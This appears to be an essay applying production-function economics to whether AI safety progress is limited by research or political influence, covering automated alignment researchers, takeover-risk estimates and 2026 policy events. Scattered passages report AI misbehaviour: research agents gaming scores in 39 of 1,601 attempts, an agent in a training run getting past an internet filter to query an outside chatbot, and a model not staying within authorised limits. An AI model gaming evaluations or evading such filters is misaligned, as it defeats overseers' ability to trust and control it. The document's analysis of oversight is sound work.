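This curve is smooth everywhere below 100. At 40 units of nitrogen the average yield is 32, and one more unit adds about 0.6, because nitrogen is the limiting input on 60 per cent of the plots. The elasticity of substitution is zero on every plot, but it is 0.375 for the whole field if extra water raises each plot's supply by the same percentage.

If units vary enough, an industry can have a Cobb-Douglas production function even when each unit uses inputs in fixed proportions. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a 1955 article in which Hendrik Houthakker derived this result for units whose input requirements follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few units are very different from the rest.

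AI safety may work like the field, with published techniques in place of nitrogen and the number of techniques that safety advocates could persuade each company to adopt in place of water. If there are 40 published techniques that every company can read about, and 60 per cent of companies could be persuaded to adopt more than 40, another technique has its full effect in those companies and none in the others. An analyst with only industry averages would conclude that it has 60 per cent of its full effect everywhere. A funder who knows which companies have reached their limit can spend on influence there and on techniques that suit the rest, and will do better than the average suggests.

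Conversely, the company with a backlog of monitoring methods has a σ of zero, because its output was min(R, I), but this doesn't imply that σ is zero for AI safety as a whole.

### What a test for AI safety would need

A test of σ for research and influence would first need a measure of preparedness that doesn't just count inputs, such as papers for research and safety laws for influence. The share of dangerous actions that safeguards stop when outside testers attack every company's deployed systems, using the same tests, would be closer to preparedness. This measure would still leave out risks that nobody yet knows how to test for.

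Estimating σ would also require changes in each input while the other stays the same. Such changes are rare because an alarming incident tends to bring money for research and pressure for regulation at the same time. Ho and Whitfill think that economists have learned most of what they can from existing data on AI research, and propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. In AI safety, a funder could assign engineers to some companies' safety teams at random, and a regulator could phase in a testing requirement for companies in random order. Together, these would produce companies with more research, more influence, both or neither. However, published techniques would spread to the comparison companies, and a company might tighten its safeguards before its own deadline. The experiment would also measure σ within companies, which may be lower than σ for the field.

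A survey would be cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The same questions would work for research and influence. If doubling research multiplies preparedness by a, doubling influence multiplies it by b, and doubling both multiplies it by c, then under CES

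- σ is below 1 if a × b is less than c
- σ is 1 if a × b equals c
- σ is above 1 if a × b is greater than c

With constant returns to scale, c is 2. If someone expects a 30 per cent gain from doubling research and a 40 per cent gain from doubling influence, a × b is 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.55.

The answers would have to be very precise, because σ is about 0.85 if both gains are 40 per cent and about 1.7 if both are 45 per cent. Few people who work on AI safety could say with confidence whether twice the influence would make the world 40 or 45 per cent better prepared. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate high and low values of σ more clearly, but people would also have to judge a situation much further from anything they have seen.

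## What happens when AI makes safety research cheap

Suppose AI systems learn to do safety research and multiply the stock of research by 100, while the stock of influence stays the same. If the scarcest input limits progress, preparedness should hardly rise. The table shows the factor by which preparedness rises from three starting points, under the CES function with equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Equal stocks | Ten times as much research as influence | Ten times as much influence as research |
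|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 50.5 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 20.9 | 38 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.1 | 10 |

When research and influence start from equal stocks, preparedness rises about 50-fold if the two are perfect substitutes. At ρ = −1, preparedness doesn't quite double, because the fixed stock of influence caps it at twice its starting level.

ρ makes no difference in the last column, where a field starts with 10 units of research and 100 of influence and ends with 1,000 and 100. Because the inputs have equal weights, swapping their amounts doesn't change preparedness. The new amounts are ten times the original ones swapped, so preparedness rises tenfold at every ρ. If research is the scarcer input today, even someone who thinks the two are poor substitutes should expect a large gain from automation.

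Small disagreements about the effect of doubling an input lead to large disagreements about the effect of much cheaper research. If doubling either input would raise preparedness by 40 per cent, CES with constant returns implies that a hundredfold increase in research alone would raise it 6.5-fold. If the figure is 45 per cent, preparedness would rise 26-fold. Both projections assume that σ stays constant as the ratio of research to policy influence rises a hundredfold, which may not be true.

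### The weak-link argument

The same arithmetic applies inside research. Economists call a task that holds back the whole a weak link. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among them to make progress as fast as possible. Let s be the share of the budget that it spends on machines. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of

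(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Roughly a third of American research spending goes on things other than labour. With s at a third and σ at 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast.

This figure is 1.5 × 1.5. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can move a third of its budget to the human tasks, which then get half as much money again. The other factor of 1.5 comes from removing the machine tasks as a constraint. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the whole economy that includes only this second effect:

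(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, preparedness has a ceiling of 2, as the table shows. If AI made research free, a funder who had been spending equally on research and influence could exceed that ceiling by moving her research money to influence. Preparedness would rise fourfold if the price of influence stayed constant. In practice, influence would probably get more expensive as she bought more of it, so the gain would be smaller.

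In Jones's model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be four times as fast, and if it took over 90 per cent, progress would be 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of these tasks, even if it is infinitely productive.

These results depend on σ being well below 1. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median σ of about 0.5, but these are based on differences between people on a team, not between machines. Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even though computing power grew enormously, which is what a low σ would produce. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that we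 have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The history of computers is a weaker guide to AI that can choose hypotheses itself, because such a system would remove some of the weak links that limited earlier machines. Whether the argument still holds depends on which tasks people would still have to do.

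### Ideas, labour, compute and checking

Safety research takes ideas, labour to write code and run experiments, computing power, and people to check whether a result means what it seems to mean. A production function for preparedness therefore has a second production function nested inside it, which turns these four inputs into research.

Suppose labour, ideas, compute and human checking matter equally at the start, and σ between them is 0.5. If AI multiplies labour alone by 100, research rises by a third. If ideas and compute also grow a hundredfold, research rises 3.9-fold. That assumption is generous, because AI doesn't create chips as easily as it creates labour. Research can't rise more than fourfold while human checking stays fixed. It rises a hundredfold only if checking grows a hundredfold too.

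Starting from equal stocks of research and influence, a 3.9-fold rise in research raises preparedness 1.6-fold at ρ = −1 and 2.4-fold at ρ = 1. A hundredfold rise raises it 2-fold at ρ = −1 and 50-fold at ρ = 1. So if human checking remains scarce, research grows so little that the elasticity between research and influence matters much less.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. He argues that human judgement remains critical but that AI changes where it matters most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that checking is likely to be especially hard to automate for alignment. Some alignment tasks have no clear success criterion, and people judge them unreliably. One example is deciding what a model's good behaviour in tests implies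 about how a more capable model will behave in use.

If developers train AI on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment before anyone found the error. Additional research could then make the world less safe, even if the AI agents that produced it weren't trying to deceive anyone. The CES function rules this out because, in it, more research never lowers preparedness.

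Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence from many studies. Copies of one AI model share their training, so they are likely to make related mistakes. For example, if the errors in 100 equally precise studies have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging the studies is only as informative as averaging about nine independent ones. Adding more studies with the same correlation could never make the average more informative than that of ten independent studies.

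*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, contrasts two views of what this means for researchers today. If human research and research by AI add together, AI's contribution will soon far exceed anything people do now. If research by AI is useful only to the extent that people can direct and judge it, the two multiply, and what people learn now will make later research by AI more valuable. One reply argues that better methods of overseeing AI would help more than personal expertise, because they would let researchers on every problem use more capable models safely. In the nested function, such methods would increase the supply of checking.

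### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Two experiments at Anthropic show how far AI can already replace labour and ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers had reached 23 per cent in seven days. The agents reached 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000.

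The best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on new coding tasks, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. The technical report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, says that the bottleneck today is a shortage of researchers to pursue the field's many exciting directions.

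In the second experiment, from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

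Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The rules forbade agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data. An evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

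On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced its score, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

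For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

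Chen and colleagues say that the agents and humans can't be compared directly. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because the scores are noisy. Anthropic reports in its summary that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average across proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

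People had also done much of the checking in advance by choosing and validating the benchmarks. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, but starting them from a human idea made no difference to the results. This counts against the multiplicative view for problems that already have good benchmarks, but not for problems that people don't yet know how to measure. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title is more accurate.

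The agents also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did, and agents that tried harder would need more checking.

### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Even if AI makes safety research much faster, researchers may not get more of it done before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is six years away at today's pace. If AI makes both capabilities research and safety research ten times faster, AGI arrives in about seven months, and safety researchers have done the same six years' worth of work as they would have without automation. If only capabilities research speeds up, they have done about seven months' worth. In both cases, campaigners and legislators have about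 seven months instead of six years.

One forecast from early 2026 predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. It rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up, based on seven factors. Capabilities research averages 6.4 and safety research 5.2. The ratings are one forecaster's judgements averaged with those of several AI models.

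The two most heavily weighted factors, feedback and compute, nearly cancel out. Capabilities research has much clearer feedback (an average rating of 7.5, against 3.4 for safety research) because a developer can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. But it also depends more on compute, so extra labour helps it less, and safety research scores higher on this factor, at 8.1 against 4.5. Most of the remaining gap comes from safety research's greater need for new insights, companies' commercial incentives, and the risk that misaligned AI would sabotage safety work. Doubling the weight on compute would almost close the gap.

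Ratings also vary a lot within safety research. Alignment theory has the lowest rating of all ten areas, at 4.0, because it is hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. Testing for dangerous capabilities is rated 5.9, higher than improving the algorithms used in pre-training, the first stage of building a model.

A critic of the forecast replied that feedback on capabilities will get slower. Once AI can do week-long tasks, the critic argued, developers will need weeks to test an improvement unless they find a good shortcut, while researchers will still be able to study many safety questions in minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could instead improve more slowly than capability on harder safety problems, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Both could be right,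 because the critic's claim covers many but not all areas of alignment research.

Another commenter pointed out that some safety work benefits from quantity even when quality is mediocre. Researchers who test monitoring systems can use thousands of clumsy examples of an AI trying to insert a hidden flaw into code. A thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training would be much less useful. The forecaster agreed but had left this factor out of the ratings.

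### Could AI make influence cheaper too?

AI could also do some of the work of gaining and using influence. It can draft bills and consultation responses, and it can monitor companies. In the August experiment, an AI monitor checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for signs of cheating, which would have taken people a very long time. A regulator could search companies' incident logs in the same way, but it would need legal access to them and the power to act on what it found.

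Suppose that drafting, monitoring and legal authority contribute equally to influence, again with a σ of 0.5. If AI multiplies drafting and monitoring by 100 and authority doesn't change, influence rises 2.9-fold. Combined with the 3.9-fold rise in research, this raises preparedness 3.3-fold at ρ = −1, to about twice the level that the rise in research alone would produce. Even partial automation of influence would therefore be valuable if research and influence are poor substitutes.

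Persuasion is different because opponents can use the same tools. If success depends on advocates' effort relative to that of the companies they want to regulate, a tool that makes both sides a hundred times more productive does not change the balance. The companies that build the best AI may also be the first to use it for lobbying. Officials may also start to ignore letters if they receive a hundred times as many.

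One reply to the 2025 post lists policy among the problems that will be hard to speed up with AI, but doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that a minister can read only so many briefings, and a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. Governments could also give some of this work to AI, but they would first need good reason to trust it, and that would require more of the checking that is already scarce in safety research.

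## Whether political will or research is the binding input today

*The bottleneck is political will not research* argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, because good safety practices exist but companies don't apply them. It says competition keeps companies from adopting these practices voluntarily, and governments don't enforce them because few policymakers believe in the danger. The author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

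In the essay, political will means roughly how far the people who set, enforce and publicly explain policy have moved from first hearing about a risk to acting on it. It is narrower than influence, which also includes personal ties inside AI companies.

### Good practices that go unused

The main evidence for the first premise is a remark by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Five years ago, he thought that preventing misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks there is a list of 40 things, "none of which seem that hard", that would remove much of the problem. He has also become far more pessimistic about how many of these things companies have the time or desire to do.

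In the comments, one reader doubted that current practices are sufficient. Another vaguely recalled that Shlegeris had limited his claim to AI of roughly human ability, which would exclude superintelligence. The author accepted that limit and replied that companies are neglecting cheap measures against the risks of present and near-future systems. Some of these measures, such as incident reporting, would also show whether the rest are enough. The reply is good for near-term systems, but someone who thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence can accept it and still think research is the bottleneck.

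The essay cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management as evidence that companies neglect good practices. Anthropic has the highest score, 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice found at any rated company would score 59 per cent, so Anthropic could gain 24 of the 65 points it lacks by copying other companies. The remaining 41 points require practices that none of the companies has, and the ratings don't show whether those need more will or more research.

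The essay's other examples are similarly mixed. No country requires companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although people have advocated this for years and the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it. That looks like a clear lack of political will. Anthropic has more than once trained models in a way that rewards them for making their written reasoning look good, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. This was accidental, so the company needed better procedures more than persuasion.

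In a third case, the missing input is closer to research. Constitutional classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and the essay's author considers them one of the most effective measures against misuse. More than a year after the paper that introduced them, there is still no ready-made software library that a smaller company could install, so each company's safety team, often only a handful of people, has to rebuild the technique. The author calls this a failure of coordination and recommends building the library. But a usable technique counts as research, so more research would probably increase adoption here even if nobody became more willing to adopt the technique.

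### Competition and awareness

The essay gives little direct evidence for the third premise. Its argument that enforcement is necessary rests mainly on the fact that companies under competitive pressure haven't adopted the practices.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that racing isn't always rational. In his example, two countries could build superintelligence, and the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

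Suppose that winning the race and surviving is worth 100 to you and extinction is worth nothing. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 on average. Holding back is worth 90 per cent of the value you place on a shared outcome, so it beats rushing if you value that outcome at more than about 56. If the rival rushes, letting it win is worth at most 40, so rushing is the better choice. Racing and restraint can therefore both be stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

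This weakens the claim that only enforcement can work, but it strengthens the case for raising awareness. Carlsmith points out that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush no matter what the other country does.

The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. This is a personal estimate based on two years of meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies. The author also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. Only one mentions "takeover", and less than 1 per cent explicitly mention risks to humanity's existence. An exact-word search can miss related concerns, however, and a commenter found that about 7 per cent of the submissions raise concerns about losing control of AI. The submissions therefore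 show some awareness of the risks, but less alarm than the author would like.

About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay gives a doubling time of roughly 5.5 months for this number, but that rate can describe only part of the period. Growth from five members to 40 over three and a half years would mean a doubling time of 14 months, and even growth from one member would mean nearly eight.

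More conversations may not help if policymakers have already heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reported after an international summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider talk of AGI impolite and associate it with American imperialism. The essay argues that this is a reason to have advocates independent of American companies. It adds that Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand, which suggests that research helped him persuade people.

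Evidence about AI may also persuade people more effectively than advocates. The author concedes that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, and the White House meeting that followed may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society organisation combined. In the author's meetings, however, officials worried about hacking but not about loss of control, and some asked whether it was all hype.

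The essay's own evidence on persuasion suggests that influence is hard to gain. It cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that advocates need to repeat the message through many independent voices. If so, each unit of influence takes many meetings, and a funder has to weigh the cost of those meetings against the high marginal product of influence. In Canada, however, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI formed a cross-party group of members of parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

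### What the conclusion requires

The essay's conclusion is about how much another unit of effort would add in advocacy compared with research. This is closest to the first of the four meanings of "limits", with each input's cost taken into account. For the conclusion to hold, research must have a low marginal product relative to its cost at today's mix of inputs. Preparedness doesn't need to have a ceiling, let alone follow a Leontief function.

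The essay supports the comparison with a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to each advocate in American AI governance. Suppose that these headcounts measure the stocks of research and policy influence, that the two inputs have equal weights, and that both kinds of worker cost the same. One more advocate then adds as much as 1.9 more researchers at σ = 2, 3.6 under Cobb-Douglas and 13 at σ = 0.5, so extra money is better spent on advocacy in all three cases. The essay suggests moving to one advocate per researcher, or even three. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal costs, the first ratio is best if advocacy has a weight of 0.5, and the second if it has a weight of 0.75.

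The advocate who made this count in 2025 argues for the same shift by comparing governance research to surveying on a building site. A surveyor makes every carpenter a little more productive, which is valuable if there are a thousand carpenters and nearly worthless if there are two. Governance research likewise helps only by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are few advocates.

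This argument is multiplicative. If research makes each advocate more effective in proportion to R^a, the output is

S = I · R^a

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, although its exponents add up to more than one. If researchers and advocates cost the same, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is a, the exponent on researchers. A ratio of 3.6 is best only if a is 3.6, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes each advocate twelve times as effective, and that is hard to believe. So if governance research works only through advocates, the field has too few advocates, even though σ is 1 and more research always adds something.

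The argument is much weaker for technical research, because companies adopt some techniques without any advocate urging them to. It also doesn't apply to all governance research. The essay itself recommends studying which arguments persuade officials, turning general rules into specific requirements for companies, and demonstrating risks. Its author uses Anthropic's paper on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents behaved harmfully in tests, in every presentation to policymakers. Such research helps advocates influence policy, so moving the people who do it into advocacy could leave advocates with less evidence to present.

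The author also expects the conclusion to become more true over time, because AI will automate research sooner than agreement between people. Under CES, automating research first would raise the output elasticity of influence only if σ is below 1.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how far political will could reduce the risk of AI takeover. Under his Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement slows AI development and enforces safety rules. The essay reports that he put the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A, a reduction of 84 per cent.

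Greenblatt replied in the comments that he now expects a significantly smaller decrease, and that much depends on how well governments implement the plan. His newer figures fall from about 45 to 19 per cent, a cut of 58 per cent. A near-ideal version of Plan A would roughly halve the 19 per cent. The essay's author answers that the quality of implementation depends largely on political will. That is plausible, but inspectors also need methods that work, which come from research.

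The newer figures accompany *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt among the scenario's six authors. The scenario presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen.

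By these estimates, an advocacy campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, would lower takeover risk by about 0.26 points. Research that lowered the risk under Plan D by 0.3 points would achieve about the same, as long as Plan D remained by far the more likely outcome. It is an open question which would cost a funder less.

But Greenblatt's estimates can't show how easily research and influence replace each other. If preparedness is measured by the odds of avoiding takeover, it rises about 3.5-fold, from 55:45 under Plan D to 81:19 under Plan A. Under Leontief, with influence as the scarcer input, 3.5 times as much influence could produce this rise. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, it could come from 12 times as much influence with research unchanged. If both stocks grew 3.5-fold, a CES function would give the same result whatever its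 σ. The estimates fit all three cases because they don't include the size of either stock.

The difference between the plans also reflects both influence and research. Plan A gives researchers ten more years, so the stock of research when superintelligence arrives would be much larger than under Plan D. Some of the fall from 45 to 19 per cent therefore comes from the extra research, although political will made that research possible.

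Two more estimates would help to separate the effects:

| | Research available without a delay | Research available after ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D's political will | 45% | not estimated |
| Plan A's political will | not estimated | 19% |

For the top right cell, Greenblatt would have to imagine today's companies and governments receiving ten years' worth of safety research overnight. For the bottom left, he would have to imagine Plan A's rules and enforcement without the delay.

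Suppose he put the top right cell at 35 per cent and the bottom left at 30 per cent. The extra research alone would multiply the odds of avoiding takeover by 1.5, and the extra influence alone by 1.9. The product of these is 2.9, less than the 3.5 for both together, so σ would be below 1. If he put both cells at 30 per cent, the product would be 3.6 and σ would be slightly above 1, so changing one guess by five points would reverse the conclusion.

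The result also depends on treating the odds as preparedness. In Cook and Corlouer's model, preparedness rises linearly with the logarithm of the odds, and under that assumption the same four estimates could give a different σ. It would be better to ask which combinations of research and influence carry equal risk, for example how much more research would make up for losing a tenth of today's influence. The answers would trace an isoquant directly, without requiring a scale for preparedness.

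### Carlsmith's case for doing both

Carlsmith agrees with much of the case for political will. He calls it "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint of AI development, and supports efforts to inform people about the danger. He also thinks AI can help less with winning restraint than with alignment research, because restraint depends on human interests and decisions. But he rejects the view that the AI safety community should give up technical alignment work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. The political-will essay argues for shifting effort towards advocacy without stopping research, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

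Carlsmith's main reason is that a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time well. He expects an international agreement to be hard to sustain for decades, because a new government could withdraw and inspectors would struggle to verify that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. If the agreement ended before researchers had made progress, the race would resume and be about as dangerous as before. He therefore thinks a good agreement would leave room for alignment research on real AI systems and set standards that a developer could meet to go on to the next stage. Researchers would have to work out those standards and how to test for them.

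He also estimates when a delay is worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Safe superintelligence might remove both risks, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. On these figures, waiting must lower the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

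Plan A would easily pass this test. If the ten-year delay accounted for the whole 26-point fall in risk, it would lower the risk by an average of 2.6 points a year. If it accounted for a quarter of the fall, it would lower the risk by 0.65 points a year, and whether it passed would depend on how one weighs present lives against future ones. If researchers stopped working, the delay alone would probably fail the test.

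Technical work also matters if AI development is never restrained. Plan A has only a 5 to 20 per cent chance, so the world will probably have to manage with less political will than it requires, and whatever techniques exist by then will have to be cheap enough for reluctant companies to adopt. Carlsmith accepts that someone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades would save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

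Efforts to gain influence can also do harm. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power, give up ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a political backlash. The political-will essay gives less weight to the risk of backlash, on the grounds that AI policy is already partisan and current rules are already flawed, but both could still get worse.

Verification is the clearest case where political will depends on research. Some critics of the political-will essay expect political will to rise by itself and verification to become the bottleneck. Its author thinks basic methods are good enough to start with. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from the scenario. In it, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring adds perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But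 those methods track chips, so they don't solve Carlsmith's problem of secret work on algorithms.

Neither essay gives a best split between research and advocacy for the whole field. Carlsmith's argument shows only that the field should do some of both. An individual can still specialise, and a technical researcher who would make a good advocate may do more good by switching.

### Staff, money and access

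The 3.6 ratio comes from a count of 202.5 full-time equivalents in research on American AI governance and 55.75 in advocacy. The advocate who made the count used public websites and LinkedIn profiles, and excluded technical alignment researchers, government employees and most people based outside the United States. He also left out his own ten-person organisation, which most of the field's large donors had declined to fund. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Some researchers also talk to officials. He assumes that they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective as full-time advocates, and still gets a ratio of nearly three to one.

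This ratio compares two kinds of governance work rather than research with influence. Some governance researchers have influence because officials consult them. The count also leaves out technical researchers, who supply most of the techniques. Staff numbers measure yearly effort, while the models compare stocks.

The essay cites a 2025 estimate that about 500 people worldwide work at roughly 45 non-technical AI safety organisations. It assumes that, as in America, only about a fifth of them work in advocacy. The UN's climate convention, by contrast, has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. The author admits that the comparison is loose, since the climate figure includes industry groups and the environmental movement is more than fifty years old. The comparison suggests that advocacy has room to grow, but it doesn't show how much another advocate would achieve.

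Access to officials is a more direct measure of influence. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI. Industry attended 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone attended ten. If officials listen to each side in proportion to how often they meet it, advocates get little attention, but an extra meeting would increase their share by far more than it would increase industry's.

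Money is split more evenly than staff between research and influence, at least in the older figures. In Cook's 2022 classification of Open Philanthropy's grants, nearly half of the money went to influence. But he counted building the AI safety community as influence, so this doesn't show that donors were spending heavily on lobbying or campaigns. The political-will essay reports an impression that new research organisations get funding more easily than new advocacy groups.

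Leaders in the field seem to share the essay's priorities. In a February 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security, they ranked advocacy, policy and governance highest. Because they know both research and advocacy, their ranking is some evidence that the next dollar is better spent on advocacy, though they may have influenced one another.

### Policy events in late 2026

Recent events show some growth in influence, but it is less clear that more safety research has come into use.

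In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause restrained development, but it isn't clear evidence of greater influence, because the company was reacting to a failure of its own systems and had commercial reasons to act. The pause will be evidence that more safety research is being used only if the new safeguards come from that research and stay in place after training resumes.

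OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is a better example of research in use, because a safety test appears to have changed a product decision. It also counts against the claim that companies under competitive pressure never act voluntarily, although we can infer little from one delayed model about the other practices on Shlegeris's list.

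On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It is evidence of slightly more soft influence, because critics can hold the companies to a public promise. It won't be evidence that research is being used until an auditor tests something and a company changes its behaviour as a result. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI, so the accord is weak evidence that the government would enforce anything.

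State law gives firmer evidence of influence. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers have to register from November 2026. Unlike the accord, the act places legal duties on companies, so it adds hard influence even before then. It will also be a small test of the political-will essay's argument. If companies respond by quickly adopting methods they already knew about, a lack of will was holding those methods back. Research is the missing input if companies file the paperwork but neither they nor the state can tell whether a model is safe.
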